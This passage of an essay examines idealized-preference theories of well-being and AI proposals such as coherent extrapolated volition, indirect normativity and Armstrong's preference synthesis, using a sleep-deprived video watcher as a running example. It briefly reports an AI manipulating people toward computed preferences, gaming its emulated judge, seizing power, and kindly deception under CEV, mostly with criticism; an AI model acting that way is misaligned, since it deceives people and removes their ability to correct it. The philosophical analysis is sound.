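| Actual | Whatever she happens to believe | None required | The next video |
| Informed | Accurate information about her options, not necessarily complete | Some, but not perfect | To stop at midnight, having checked when she has to leave |
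| Ideal | Complete, with unlimited powers of thought | Full | Thirty minutes of videos, then sleep |

The usual example of consistency is transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Suppose Ana prefers videos to a novel, the novel to sleep, and sleep to videos. If she would pay a penny for each swap to something she prefers, three swaps would leave her where she started and three pennies poorer. An ideal preference can't be part of such a circle, but on some versions an informed preference can, provided that the inconsistency isn't too serious for the choice at hand.

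Fumagalli defends informed preferences as a middle position between actual and ideal preferences, and thinks the usual criticisms do cast doubt on those two. Actual preferences often rest on mistakes. Ideal preferences depend on notions such as "complete information" and "unlimited cognition", which critics say nobody can define without making value judgements. However, Fumagalli lets the amount of information required for an informed preference vary with the person and the choice, so someone still has to decide how much is enough in each case.

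One method he discusses, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, is meant to stay close to what people do. It counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Ana chose videos on eighty nights and sleep on twenty, so the method ranks neither above the other. An analyst may set aside choices that result from demonstrable mistakes, such as those made on nights when she misread the clock. If that removed all eighty video nights, sleep would count as better, but if even one remained, the two would still be unranked. The method is cautious and avoids inventing a hidden rational Ana, but it will often give an app no basis for acting.

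An informed preference also has the practical advantage that Ana can form it. The app can tell her when she has to leave in the morning, then ask her again. Brandt's procedure is near this part of the scale because it uses available facts, while Railton's advisor is at the far end.

### What a system would need to know about Ana

On the first version, the next video is good for Ana because she wants it. On the second, she learns what it contains and how tired it will make her, and she may stop wanting it. On the third, she has also lived through every life open to her, including some with long, quiet evenings, and she may have lost all interest in short videos and want only to read difficult novels. On the fourth, the fully informed Ana remembers that the actual Ana can't follow a plot after a day of caring for her parent, so she wants her to watch videos for half an hour and then sleep.

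The half hour could come from a calculation like this one, which uses invented numbers. Suppose the advisor, imagining herself in Ana's place, values the first half hour of videos at 4, the second at 1 and any more at 0, and subtracts 2 for each half hour of lost sleep. Thirty minutes scores 4 − 2 = 2 and an hour scores 5 − 4 = 1, so thirty minutes is best. Before an early drive to the hospital, the advisor might subtract 5 per half hour of lost sleep, and then even thirty minutes scores −1, which is worse than watching nothing. Before a free morning, she might subtract only 0.5, and then an hour scores 4 and thirty minutes 3.5, so an hour is better. A fixed limit of half an hour therefore only approximates what the advisor wants. She would also want Ana to check the next day's appointments before opening the app, for the same reason she would want her to look up the film times.

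The advisor's goodwill is harder to specify. Shemmer compares her to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. His wish reflects his own goals and doesn't show that cleaning is good for the neighbour. If Ana's informed self wanted leisure for herself and hard work for Ana, we would conclude that the informed self was perverse, not that hard work was good for Ana. The natural fix, requiring the advisor to be benevolent, is circular because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define that.

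Railton's wording offers a partial way out. He asks what the advisor would want if she were to find *herself* in Ana's condition, so ordinary self-concern could do the work of benevolence. Yet he concedes that an advisor may be psychologically unable to set aside her present desires when she imagines this. (Shemmer has a further objection, about whether Ana could reasonably accept the advice.)

In a discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky outlines how a machine might construct an ideal advisor. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is his proposal for what an AI should act on.) The AI first learns to predict a person's decisions. A good model will predict that someone who mistakes bleach for water will drink it, so the AI must then separate the person's values from her beliefs, replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and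 run the model again. Finally, it gives the improved model an accurate picture of the original person, so that the model doesn't assume she would react as it does.

For Ana, the inputs would include at least these:

- her tastes, habits, health and abilities, including what she is like when tired;
- her circumstances, such as her parent's condition, tomorrow's appointments and what else she could do late at night;
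- the causal laws that connect these things, such as how losing an hour's sleep affects someone like her;
- what each option would be like for her to live through;
- her ends, separated from her false beliefs and her biases;
- a rule for how her desires would change with information and experience, and which changes to trust (Yudkowsky points out that heroin would make him want heroin, which is no reason to give him any);
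- a standard of good reasoning, including what to do when her preferences conflict;
- a standard for turning the advisor's wishes into advice about Ana's own good;
- what Ana herself knows and can do when the advice reaches her;
- a date, since Railton defines what is good for a person at a particular time.

More data would help an AI learn about Ana's health, her schedule and the effects of lost sleep. But the AI can't use her viewing log to separate her ends from her biases without further assumptions, and no amount of data can determine which standard of good reasoning or of goodwill to use.

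Railton suggests a way to start predicting an advisor's wishes without having all of this. People are often fairly sure how a small change in belief would affect a desire, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a long series of small changes might add up to full information. The app could test the first few by telling Ana at ten o'clock that she has to leave at seven and seeing whether she still wants to watch until two. But the method works only if the order in which she learns things doesn't affect what she ends up wanting, and Railton admits this is a big "if".

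## Proposals for AI to extrapolate what people would want

Railton's series of small changes is a form of extrapolation, which means computing what a person would want after specified changes, such as learning a fact or thinking for another week. The best-known plan to build an AI around extrapolation comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Yudkowsky proposes that if programmers could give a superintelligent AI any goal they liked, it should start from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

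He rejects the more obvious plan of giving the AI a short list of moral principles, because the programmers might get the principles wrong and would certainly leave some out. Arbital's later page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle, a goal their descendants would have had to live with. If the Greeks had instead told it to work out what they would want after learning and thinking more, they might have avoided their own mistakes.

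### Fred and the diamond

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for A. In one sense Fred wants box B, because it holds the diamond, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Someone who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle which of these a helper may do.

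This extrapolation is so short that people don't notice making it. Now suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone asks him what he would want an AI's code to look like. He would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. But some of his wishes already apply. He wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

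To find Fred's volition, the AI applies a procedure that Yudkowsky calls the *dynamic* to what it knows about Fred's mind and the world. The 2004 essay describes the dynamic only as "something complicated". Yudkowsky thought nobody could write it as an ordinary program, so programmers would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. In the AI's extrapolation of Fred's growth, he learns that no such beings exist, but his wish to be free of hatred gets stronger. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky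 concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

### What each clause changes

Yudkowsky defines CEV in several clauses. If people *knew more*, they would make fewer choices like Fred's choice of box A. If they *thought faster*, they would find better means to their ends. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer, after another week's thought, a plan that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. He also means this clause to cover thinking better, for example with more neurons.

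If we *were more the people we wished we were*, we would act less on desires we disown. This clause explains the verdict about Steve, and it gives second-order desires a larger role than Railton's account does. Fred's case is easy because his principle is better than his hatred. Huckleberry Finn's case is harder because his principle, that he should report Jim, is worse than the feeling that stops him. CEV would have to use its other clauses to correct his beliefs about Jim and slavery before it strengthened his resolve to act on his principles.

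The clause *had grown up farther together* includes other people in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks people improve partly by arguing with and influencing each other, so he doesn't want the AI to extrapolate who someone would become by making every decision "alone in a padded cell". But people also make each other worse, so the extrapolation may have to leave out some social influences. He concedes that nobody can predict social interaction in detail, but says the same is true of individual volition.

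The clause *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* lets people decide which parts of themselves count. Before the dynamic extrapolates Fred's volition, it checks whether he wants a given desire included. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could exclude his craving this way. But the dynamic has to consult some version of the addict, and he may answer differently during a craving. So the clause needs a starting procedure that the addict hasn't chosen. Yudkowsky accepts this and says the programmers must supply a first version good enough to work out what better version people would want. A further clause, *interpreted as we wish that interpreted*, allows the dynamic to rewrite or replace itself.

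The remaining clauses restrict the AI to matters on which the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere. Whether informed reflection would lead people to the same answers is a separate question. Coherence depends on how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. For instance, if each person in the larger group cares to degree 1 and each in the smaller group to degree 7, then for every hundred people the larger group's total is 60 and the smaller group's is 70.

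### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and he expected to replace them with something better.

*Spread* is unpredictability in a person's volition, as when the AI can predict only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would refuse a banana but complain if he didn't get one, or if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B yet would be indignant to find box A empty.

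*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps that led to it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and the result would then seem obvious. At a long distance, she could not understand it. Ana's half-hour limit is probably at a short distance, since she can follow the reasoning about tomorrow's drive. Fred's reprieve for Steve is at a medium distance, because Fred would have to change before he could accept it.

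All three measures weaken the case for acting on an extrapolation, but Yudkowsky wants them to weaken the case for "do this" faster than the case for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

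The difference comes from how many possible futures each instruction rules out. If an AI wrongly forbids one of a hundred futures, people still have ninety-nine, but if it wrongly steers them into one, they lose all the others. How much an instruction rules out therefore matters more than whether it is phrased as a prohibition. "Don't do anything except make cheesecake" is a prohibition, but it rules out nearly everything. Yudkowsky's rule handles this because it requires less agreement to avoid a narrow range of futures than to aim for one. It gives less guidance on narrow prohibitions that are very harmful, such as a ban on the only cure for a disease.

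If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky added that the rules on agreement might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first version of the dynamic, and he reclassified them as rules for a pleasant world that CEV might or might not adopt.

### Why people should not do this to each other

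Yudkowsky thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at long extrapolations and that evolution has given them a strong tendency to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". He thinks a politician who claims to serve someone's volition while that person protests is probably serving his own. He mentions parents and children as an exception that society recognises.

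Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a superintelligence. Suppose a genie explains to Fred that his wish will kill him, Fred angrily tells the genie to stop arguing, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred.

This exemption depends on the AI being much better than people at predicting volition and free of their urge to interfere. An assistant trained on human writing and human ratings is not guaranteed to be either. Until a system has shown that its long extrapolations are reliable, the restrictions on Ana's friends apply to her app for the same reasons. The app can tell her that she will regret the next video, and it may be right, but if she has heard the argument and still wants the video, the app should let her watch it under the rule for friends.

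### From one advisor to all of humanity

Much like an ideal advisor theory, CEV uses what an improved version of a person would want to guide what happens to the actual person. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended this family of theories as a promising basis for machine ethics because human values are too complex for anyone to write down.

CEV differs from Railton's account even when applied to a single person. Railton's advisor has complete information by definition, while CEV extrapolates a person step by step and tracks how far she has moved from her starting point. The extrapolated person also needn't be ideal in any respect. And Railton asks what is good for Lonnie, whereas CEV is meant to determine what an AI should do, so it has to include people's moral views and their wishes for others.

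The biggest addition is that CEV includes everyone's wishes. Arbital describes counting all living people equally. Other mammals are not counted, but if most people would decide on reflection to protect animals, CEV would protect them. Even a small minority might be enough, if it felt strongly and nobody else gained much from harming animals. Where people want different things and always would, the AI should leave them alone. For example, it should stop anything that would kill everyone but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

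This arrangement appeals partly because people who disagree about morality might agree to it in advance, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on an experiment. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that giving every living person equal weight is such an obvious point of agreement. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditional person might want to include the dead. Equal weight would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

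How the AI combines people can matter as much as how it extrapolates them. One suggestion is a parliament in which simulated delegates vote and bargain, but they need a fallback in case they can't agree. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one such fallback, which makes a randomly chosen delegate dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The other 99% then expect

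0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

from the fallback, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to build the hell.

### Where Yudkowsky now puts CEV

The same note says that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even with a long time to deliberate. Arbital similarly presents CEV as a goal for a project's second advanced AI. The first should carry out limited tasks, including one that removes the immediate danger of other people building an unsafe AI. A project is unlikely to get CEV right on the first attempt, because it requires an AI that acts on its own across an open-ended range of matters, and because terms such as "know more" are hard to specify.

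The page also considers what to do if CEV produces something terrible. Suppose 90% of people would, even after reflection, happily own artificial minds as slaves. Arbital suggests this sequence of checks:

1. Extrapolate everyone.
2. Extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, and let them accept or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
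4. Let the contributors vote again, and shut the AI down if they reject this result too.

These checks protect against a disaster but make the process less fair. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, but here the contributors have a veto, though their extrapolated selves use it. Letting the actual programmers inspect the result would be riskier in another way, because they might judge it by their current values, as the Greeks might have overruled a result that had no glorious deaths in battle.

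### Finding out what is valuable

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson point out that ideal advisor theories and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) serve different purposes. An ideal advisor theory usually *defines* what is good for someone, so it must give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV, the extrapolation of one person's volition, is a way for an AI to *find out* what is good for that person, and it can be useful without being perfectly accurate. If an ideal advisor would give someone absurd advice in one case in a million, the definition is false, but a method with that error rate would be excellent.

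This protects CEV only from objections that rely on rare or borderline cases. If extrapolation went wrong for most people, CEV would fail as a method too. Muehlhauser and Williamson therefore consider the standard objections to ideal advisors one at a time, and find that at least one still counts against the version of Personal CEV they examine.

In his reply in the discussion, Yudkowsky stresses a different requirement, that CEV be a procedure a computer could at least approximate. A theory of value can be true without meeting this requirement. He compares the problem to writing a chess program. The advice to "make good moves" doesn't help the programmer, even if a philosopher adds that good moves are wise and well informed. The programmer needs a test for winning that a computer can apply, and can then work on approximating perfect play. CEV is meant to supply something similar for helping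 people.

If CEV is a method of finding out what is right, something must also make its answers right. Yudkowsky has a companion theory, which LessWrong describes on a separate page, that defines what is right as whatever the extrapolation of a person's present way of deciding would output. An AI's approximation could be wrong about that output, but if a perfect extrapolation of Ana favoured something horrible, the theory would have no further standard for calling it a mistake. Someone who adopts CEV only as a method can reject the companion theory, but then has to explain what else makes the answers right.

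The theory does avoid one kind of mistake. If Ana took a pill that made her want to kill people, killing would not become right, because the standard depends on her current mind, not the one the pill would give her.

### Delegating the problem to a simulated person

Yudkowsky's dynamic includes many decisions about how to improve a person. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, proposed leaving those decisions to the person. The general approach is called indirect normativity, because the programmers specify how to arrive at values instead of specifying the values. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, makes it precise enough to write as code. Applied to Ana, it works roughly as follows:

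1. Define an emulation of Ana, a program that responds to everything as her brain would.
2. Define an imaginary environment in which the emulation has enormous computing power and as much time as she needs.
3. Let her think, study and use those resources until she decides how good each possible world is.
4. Give the real AI the goal of making the world score well by the values she eventually settles on.

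No one has to run steps 2 and 3. They define a number, and the AI reasons about what the number would be, as a mathematician can show that a sum is even without adding it up. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function, where the utility of a world *w* is

U(w) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection

and the AI picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that Ana would end up rating the half-hour limit at 10 and the 11 p.m. lock at 6, and a 20% chance that she would rate them at 2 and 8. The limit then has an expected score of 8.4 and the lock 6.4, so the AI chooses the limit while still unsure what she would conclude.

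Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, only the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. Its precision makes it easier to criticise. An AI might become able to seize power before it could reason well about such an abstract definition. The emulated Ana might also use her computers to predict what the real AI does. The AI could then have a reason to behave in whatever way would lead her to choose values that are easy to satisfy. This risk disappears only if her deliberation ignores the AI's behaviour.

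The proposal doesn't require separating Ana's values from her biases, but the emulated Ana still has those biases. If she tends to defer to clever arguments, unlimited computing power will give her plenty of them. She also risks becoming the person in Yudkowsky's padded cell unless she uses her resources to bring in other people. The four steps don't cover how the AI should treat the real Ana if she disagrees with her emulation.

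### Assembling a person's preferences from parts

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, published a plan in 2019 for looking inside people instead. He starts from the mental models in which they compare possibilities. A *partial preference* compares two situations that differ in one respect, with everything else held fixed, such as being rich rather than poor. The plan has these steps:

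1. Identify the partial preferences in a person's mental models, at or around a particular time.
2. Sort them into preferences about the world, preferences about her own identity, and *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her other preferences or about the whole process.
3. Group similar preferences and generalise them, so that they apply to every possible world and not only to the situations she has imagined.
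4. Add them up by weight, and let her meta-preferences change the weights.
5. Give the AI the resulting utility function, or an approximation of it.

Suppose Ana's preference for the next video over sleep has a weight of 3, and her preference for being alert in the morning has a weight of 2. With only these two preferences, the video wins. But if she has a meta-preference that her wish for videos should count only half after eleven, its weight falls to 1.5 and sleep wins. The AI uses the standards Ana has now, so it doesn't have to imagine an Ana who has lived for centuries or read everything. It still has to allow for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he thinks it will make him happy and respected, then under Armstrong's method, the AI would record that he wants happiness and respect, and would steer him away if the relationship wouldn't bring them.

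Meta-preferences can cause trouble by applying to themselves. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple principle, so it could keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong therefore starts with a fixed method of combining preferences and lets meta-preferences change it only in specified ways. *Full toy model for preference learning* tries the procedure on a simple invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. After working through the example, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

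Step 3 is probably the hardest. Someone may value happy experiences, but to apply this to every possible world, an AI would need to know which physical systems have experiences. When a commenter raised this, Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do it. He later worked on the general problem of extending concepts to new cases. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) introduces this with the example of whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as a hot dog. A person's values seem to need the same kind of extension when technology creates situations she has never imagined.

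Armstrong aimed for a result that was adequate rather than elegant, and put the chance that this approach would lead to safe AI at 10% or more. He argued that even a rough approximation would prevent obvious disasters. For example, an AI might notice that people dislike pain and that relationships can be painful, but it would also find that hardly anyone prefers total loneliness. This is reassuring if the AI understands the preferences and cares about the method's intended result, but less so if the method runs first and produces a faulty utility function for the AI to follow, because a clever AI would then pursue the function's mistaken goals.

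Armstrong's plan also departs from Yudkowsky's rule for friends. He expected people to rebel when a machine told them what they really wanted, and suggested that if the computed preferences seemed safe, the AI might subtly manipulate people towards them. That would remove people's objections, which are one of the few checks on whether the AI is right. If Ana objects to the weights the app has given her, she may just be rebelling, but her objection may also be evidence that the app got them wrong.

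*Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding up everyone's utilities, weighted by the intensity of their preferences. One difficulty is that many people have strong preferences about how others live, such as wanting them to share a religion. CEV has the same difficulty, although it might change some of those preferences before counting them.

### Using language models to extrapolate

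A simpler suggestion is to ask a language model what a person would want. Oleg Trott, in a forum post titled *Alignment*, proposed giving a capable model the goal of doing what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted". One reply called this CEV for a single person. Another objected that a model trained only to predict internet text would produce whatever usually follows such a prompt. Asked for the blueprints of a working fusion plant, it would probably write fiction, because nobody has published real ones. The same problem arises with the wishes a person would have after more thought, which are also unpublished if the person never finished thinking. Developers now train assistants well beyond predicting text, so the objection no longer applies in that form, but it raises the question of what would count as evidence that a model had extrapolated someone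 correctly.

One possible test is to have models predict how real people changed their minds. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) ran such tests on six language models, and the results bear on the clause about growing up together. The simulated citizens exchanged arguments and often changed position, as a real panel might. But they changed about as much when they couldn't see what the others had written, and far less when they only restated their starting positions. Much of the change therefore seems to have been drift rather than persuasion.

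The researchers also built agents from the profiles of actual participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about the Shin-Kori nuclear plant. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. A deliberative poll improves on ordinary conditions only modestly compared with what CEV imagines, and its recorded results can be used to check a model's predictions. A model that fails this check gives no reason to trust its account of what the same people would think after a thousand years. The researchers instead suggest using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments and perspectives, which would still help a person who wanted to do the reflecting herself.

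An AI could accurately predict that a person will change their mind without knowing whether the change is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences shifted over time, apparently for different reasons. Some participants may have been working out what they thought as they answered, which would be a reason to give their later answers more weight. Where the shifts were only noise, the later answers deserve no extra weight. If an AI extrapolated every trend in Ana's answers, its predictions would reflect random variation as well as what she had learned.

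Other work tries to automate reflection. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state reached by revising principles and judgements until they fit together, to algorithms that make a language model's judgements more consistent. It associates coherence with greater accuracy and truthfulness, so these algorithms could help an extrapolator reason about facts. Whether they would help with Ana's values is less clear, because she could make her values consistent either by giving up the videos or by giving up her disapproval of them.

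Several recent proposals still aim to improve on people's present wishes but rely on less extrapolation. *Constructive Alignment* judges events by a person's later preferences and counts a result against the system when the person would prefer a readily available revision. Ana's late night would count against the app if a simple reminder would have spared her the regret, but not if she could have avoided it only by living a different life. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner but doesn't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. It aims at nearer goals, pursued by many different people and systems.

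*Position* (2026) objects that CEV ultimately bases everything on what people would want. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any goal depends on them. CEV's conditions "knew more" and "thought faster" already cover accuracy and competence, and developers can check both today. But CEV does not guarantee honesty. If idealized people approved of some kindly deception, an AI following CEV would deceive the actual people, whereas the minimum standard would forbid this whatever anyone wanted. For example, Ana might, with full information, want her app to tell her at ten that it was already eleven. Under the minimum standard, the app would still have to tell her the right time.

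## Whether actual desires need correcting at all

CEV and the ideal advisor both assume that a person's desires need improving. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch questions the purpose of idealization, which replaces a person's actual attitudes with those she would have under better conditions, such as fuller information. His argument, which Sobel sets out before replying to it, starts with the example of a watch. If Ana wants her watch to be more reliable, she can change the battery or clean the mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on her watch. If the time were whatever her watch showed, a dying battery could never make the watch wrong, and she wouldn't have that reason to change it.

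Subjectivists hold that a person's desires make things good for her, as votes make a candidate mayor. But if more information makes her desires more accurate, they must be accurate about something, most obviously about what is good for her regardless of what she wants. Subjectivists deny that anything is good for her in that way. Yet if they leave desires uncorrected, they seem to get plainly wrong answers, such as that milk is good for a dehydrated traveller with an upset stomach because he wants it. Enoch concludes that subjectivists have a reason to count actual desires, which give bad results, but no reason of their own to count idealized desires, such as those people would have with more information, which give better results.

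### Looking for a reason to idealize

A subjectivist could say that the better results are reason enough to correct desires. Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that idealized theories get every case right, but replies that someone could devise any number of theories that do so, and that a good theory needs something more in its favour.

Lewis had suggested another reason, based on how people already justify their judgements. If Ana isn't sure whether an evening class would suit her, she tries to imagine it in detail, and she trusts the desire she ends up with more than the one she began with. Enoch agrees that people do this but explains it differently. In his view, most people assume, rightly or wrongly, that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants, and they imagine their options vividly because they think it helps them find out which things these are. They therefore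 treat their improved desires as evidence of what is good, as they treat a thermometer's reading as evidence of the temperature.

Enoch concedes that revisionary subjectivists may have a reason to idealize, though he doesn't say their theory is true. These subjectivists hold that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and they offer a replacement that keeps the habit of informing one's desires but drops the belief in independent values. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession covers several of the best-known idealizing theories.

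### What information is for

Enoch suspects that philosophers appealed to idealized desires to reach answers they already accepted. Sobel finds this implausible. A common complaint about full-information accounts is that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, so he thinks philosophers who wanted a particular answer would have picked a theory with more predictable results.

Sobel's reason for idealizing comes from a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They could do all this double-blind, with no idea which flavour ought to win. Each precaution helps to show the taster what eating that flavour is like. The procedure does have something to get right, as Enoch says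 it must, but it is a fact about an experience rather than about value.

Sobel thinks information does the same for desires in general. A desire that rests on a false picture of an option is "not actually for the option as it is". Suppose Ana wants the next video because the thumbnail makes it look like a comedy sketch, but it is a mattress advertisement. In Sobel's sense, she didn't really want that video. Subjectivists say she benefits from getting what she wants, so they need to know what that is. Sobel argues that this gives them a reason of their own to inform her.

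But the taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy. If so, the test only helps her find the means to an end she already had, and it doesn't show that information should change her ends. Sobel replies that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch demands a special reason even from theorists who admit information only about means. That reply works against Enoch, but not against the more moderate view that an AI may correct Ana's beliefs about how to get what she wants and should otherwise leave her desires alone.

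Sobel also disputes that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default. Enoch bases the default on Railton's remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him. Enoch says that the person it has to engage is the actual one. Sobel replies that visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat, and that it would be strange to refuse to do so because the resulting desires would be alien. Some actual desires are also alien to the person who has them, such as the craving that Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns, and a theory that counted every actual desire would count that craving.

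Enoch was not persuaded. He again starts, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, from the observation that these philosophers rarely count all of a person's actual responses and instead privilege some of them. Sobel's reason for doing so is incomplete. He admits that a misinformed person desires the thing in an ordinary sense, so he still has to show that her desire has less authority than an informed one. His reason also works better for discounting desires than for adding them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any may have no false picture of it to correct. To say that pineapple would be good for her, Sobel has to count a desire she doesn't have.

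Sobel mentions a different reason for idealizing, that a person with accurate information is more rational, but he sets it aside because it would require more than theorists such as Lewis ask for. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends a theory closer to this idea. On this theory, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact if she were rational. Jurjako uses "rational" to mean little more than skilled at pursuing one's ends, and does not assume that rational people would agree. The theory concerns what a person has reason to do, so even if correct, it doesn't settle what benefits her.

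### Finding out what someone values already

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked a difference between two uses of idealization. Lemaire (2016) explains the proposal before criticising it in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*. One part of a subjectivist theory connects what is good for Ana with what she values, and Dorsey thinks this part should refer to what the actual Ana values. The other part defines valuing, and Dorsey idealizes only there. On his account, Ana values an evening class only if she would favour it after considering the various ways it might turn out and removing the worst inconsistencies among her attitudes. Dorsey says that when someone's attitudes conflict, it can be unclear what that person values in the end.

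This gives the improved procedure a fact about Ana to get right, namely what she values now, and subjectivists can accept that there is such a fact. On Lemaire's reading, Dorsey also requires that Ana already favour a thing for it to be good for her, so information can rule out some of the things she favours but can't add new ones.

Lemaire thinks the distinction makes little practical difference. He gives the example of a young man who is wildly enthusiastic about becoming a philosopher, but has no idea what the career involves and gets annoyed when people try to tell him. If he could take in the facts, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist instead. Sobel's theory implies that activism is good for him, although it doesn't interest him now. Dorsey's theory avoids that result, but agrees with Sobel's that philosophy isn't good for him. Lemaire objects that both theories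 treat something he cares about deeply as if it had no value for him. He proposes that whatever matters to someone is good for that person, at least while it matters, and that the young man's coming disappointment is a separate drawback to weigh against that good.

Lemaire's main argument is that we need this principle to explain why it would be wrong to ignore the young man's enthusiasm. But there seems to be another explanation. A friend can have good reason not to sabotage his application, even if the career would do him no good, because it is his decision. Lemaire finds it hard to see why respect would require attention to something that isn't good for him, but people often respect choices they consider bad for the person who makes them. Another of his arguments is more convincing. He says that much of the pleasure of learning about wine comes from being surprised and changing one's mind,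 and that part of what is good about a new friendship is not yet knowing the other person. An advisor who already knew everything couldn't reliably judge these goods by her own reactions.

### Adding up a whole life

The other way to respond to Enoch's dilemma is to deny that actual desires give the wrong answers. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) does this with a very simple theory that counts only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. If Ana wants her phone charger only so that she can watch videos, finding the charger does not itself benefit her. Satisfied basic desires add to her welfare and frustrated ones subtract from it, each in proportion to its strength, and the total is how well her life goes.

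Heathwood's example is a thirsty man beside a polluted river. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 5, and that the illness from drinking would frustrate later desires with a combined strength of 20. He scores 5 − 20 = −15 if he drinks and −5 if he doesn't, so drinking is bad for him overall. The theory implies this without appealing to what he would want if he knew about the pollution. Quenching his thirst is still good in itself. If he were going to die a few minutes later whatever he did, drinking would score 5 and going thirsty −5, and it is hard to deny that he'd be better off with the drink.

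This extends the earlier reply about the cherry pie and also applies to the pineapple case. If someone who had never tasted pineapple tried some and loved it, she would want it while she was eating it, and she would be getting what she wanted. Her life with pineapple would therefore contain an extra satisfied desire. That would be an actual desire in that life, so nobody has to consult a better-informed version of her.

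Heathwood adds that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they still want the thing when they get it. An insomniac might see a late-night advertisement for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair and long to own one. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, getting it does him no good. If he is delighted with it and can afford it, Heathwood accepts that he is better off, however manipulative the advertisement was.

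The half-hour limit on Ana's videos can also be justified without an ideal advisor. The figures in the advisor's calculation could equally measure the desires that Ana would actually satisfy tonight and frustrate tomorrow, and half an hour would still be the best choice.

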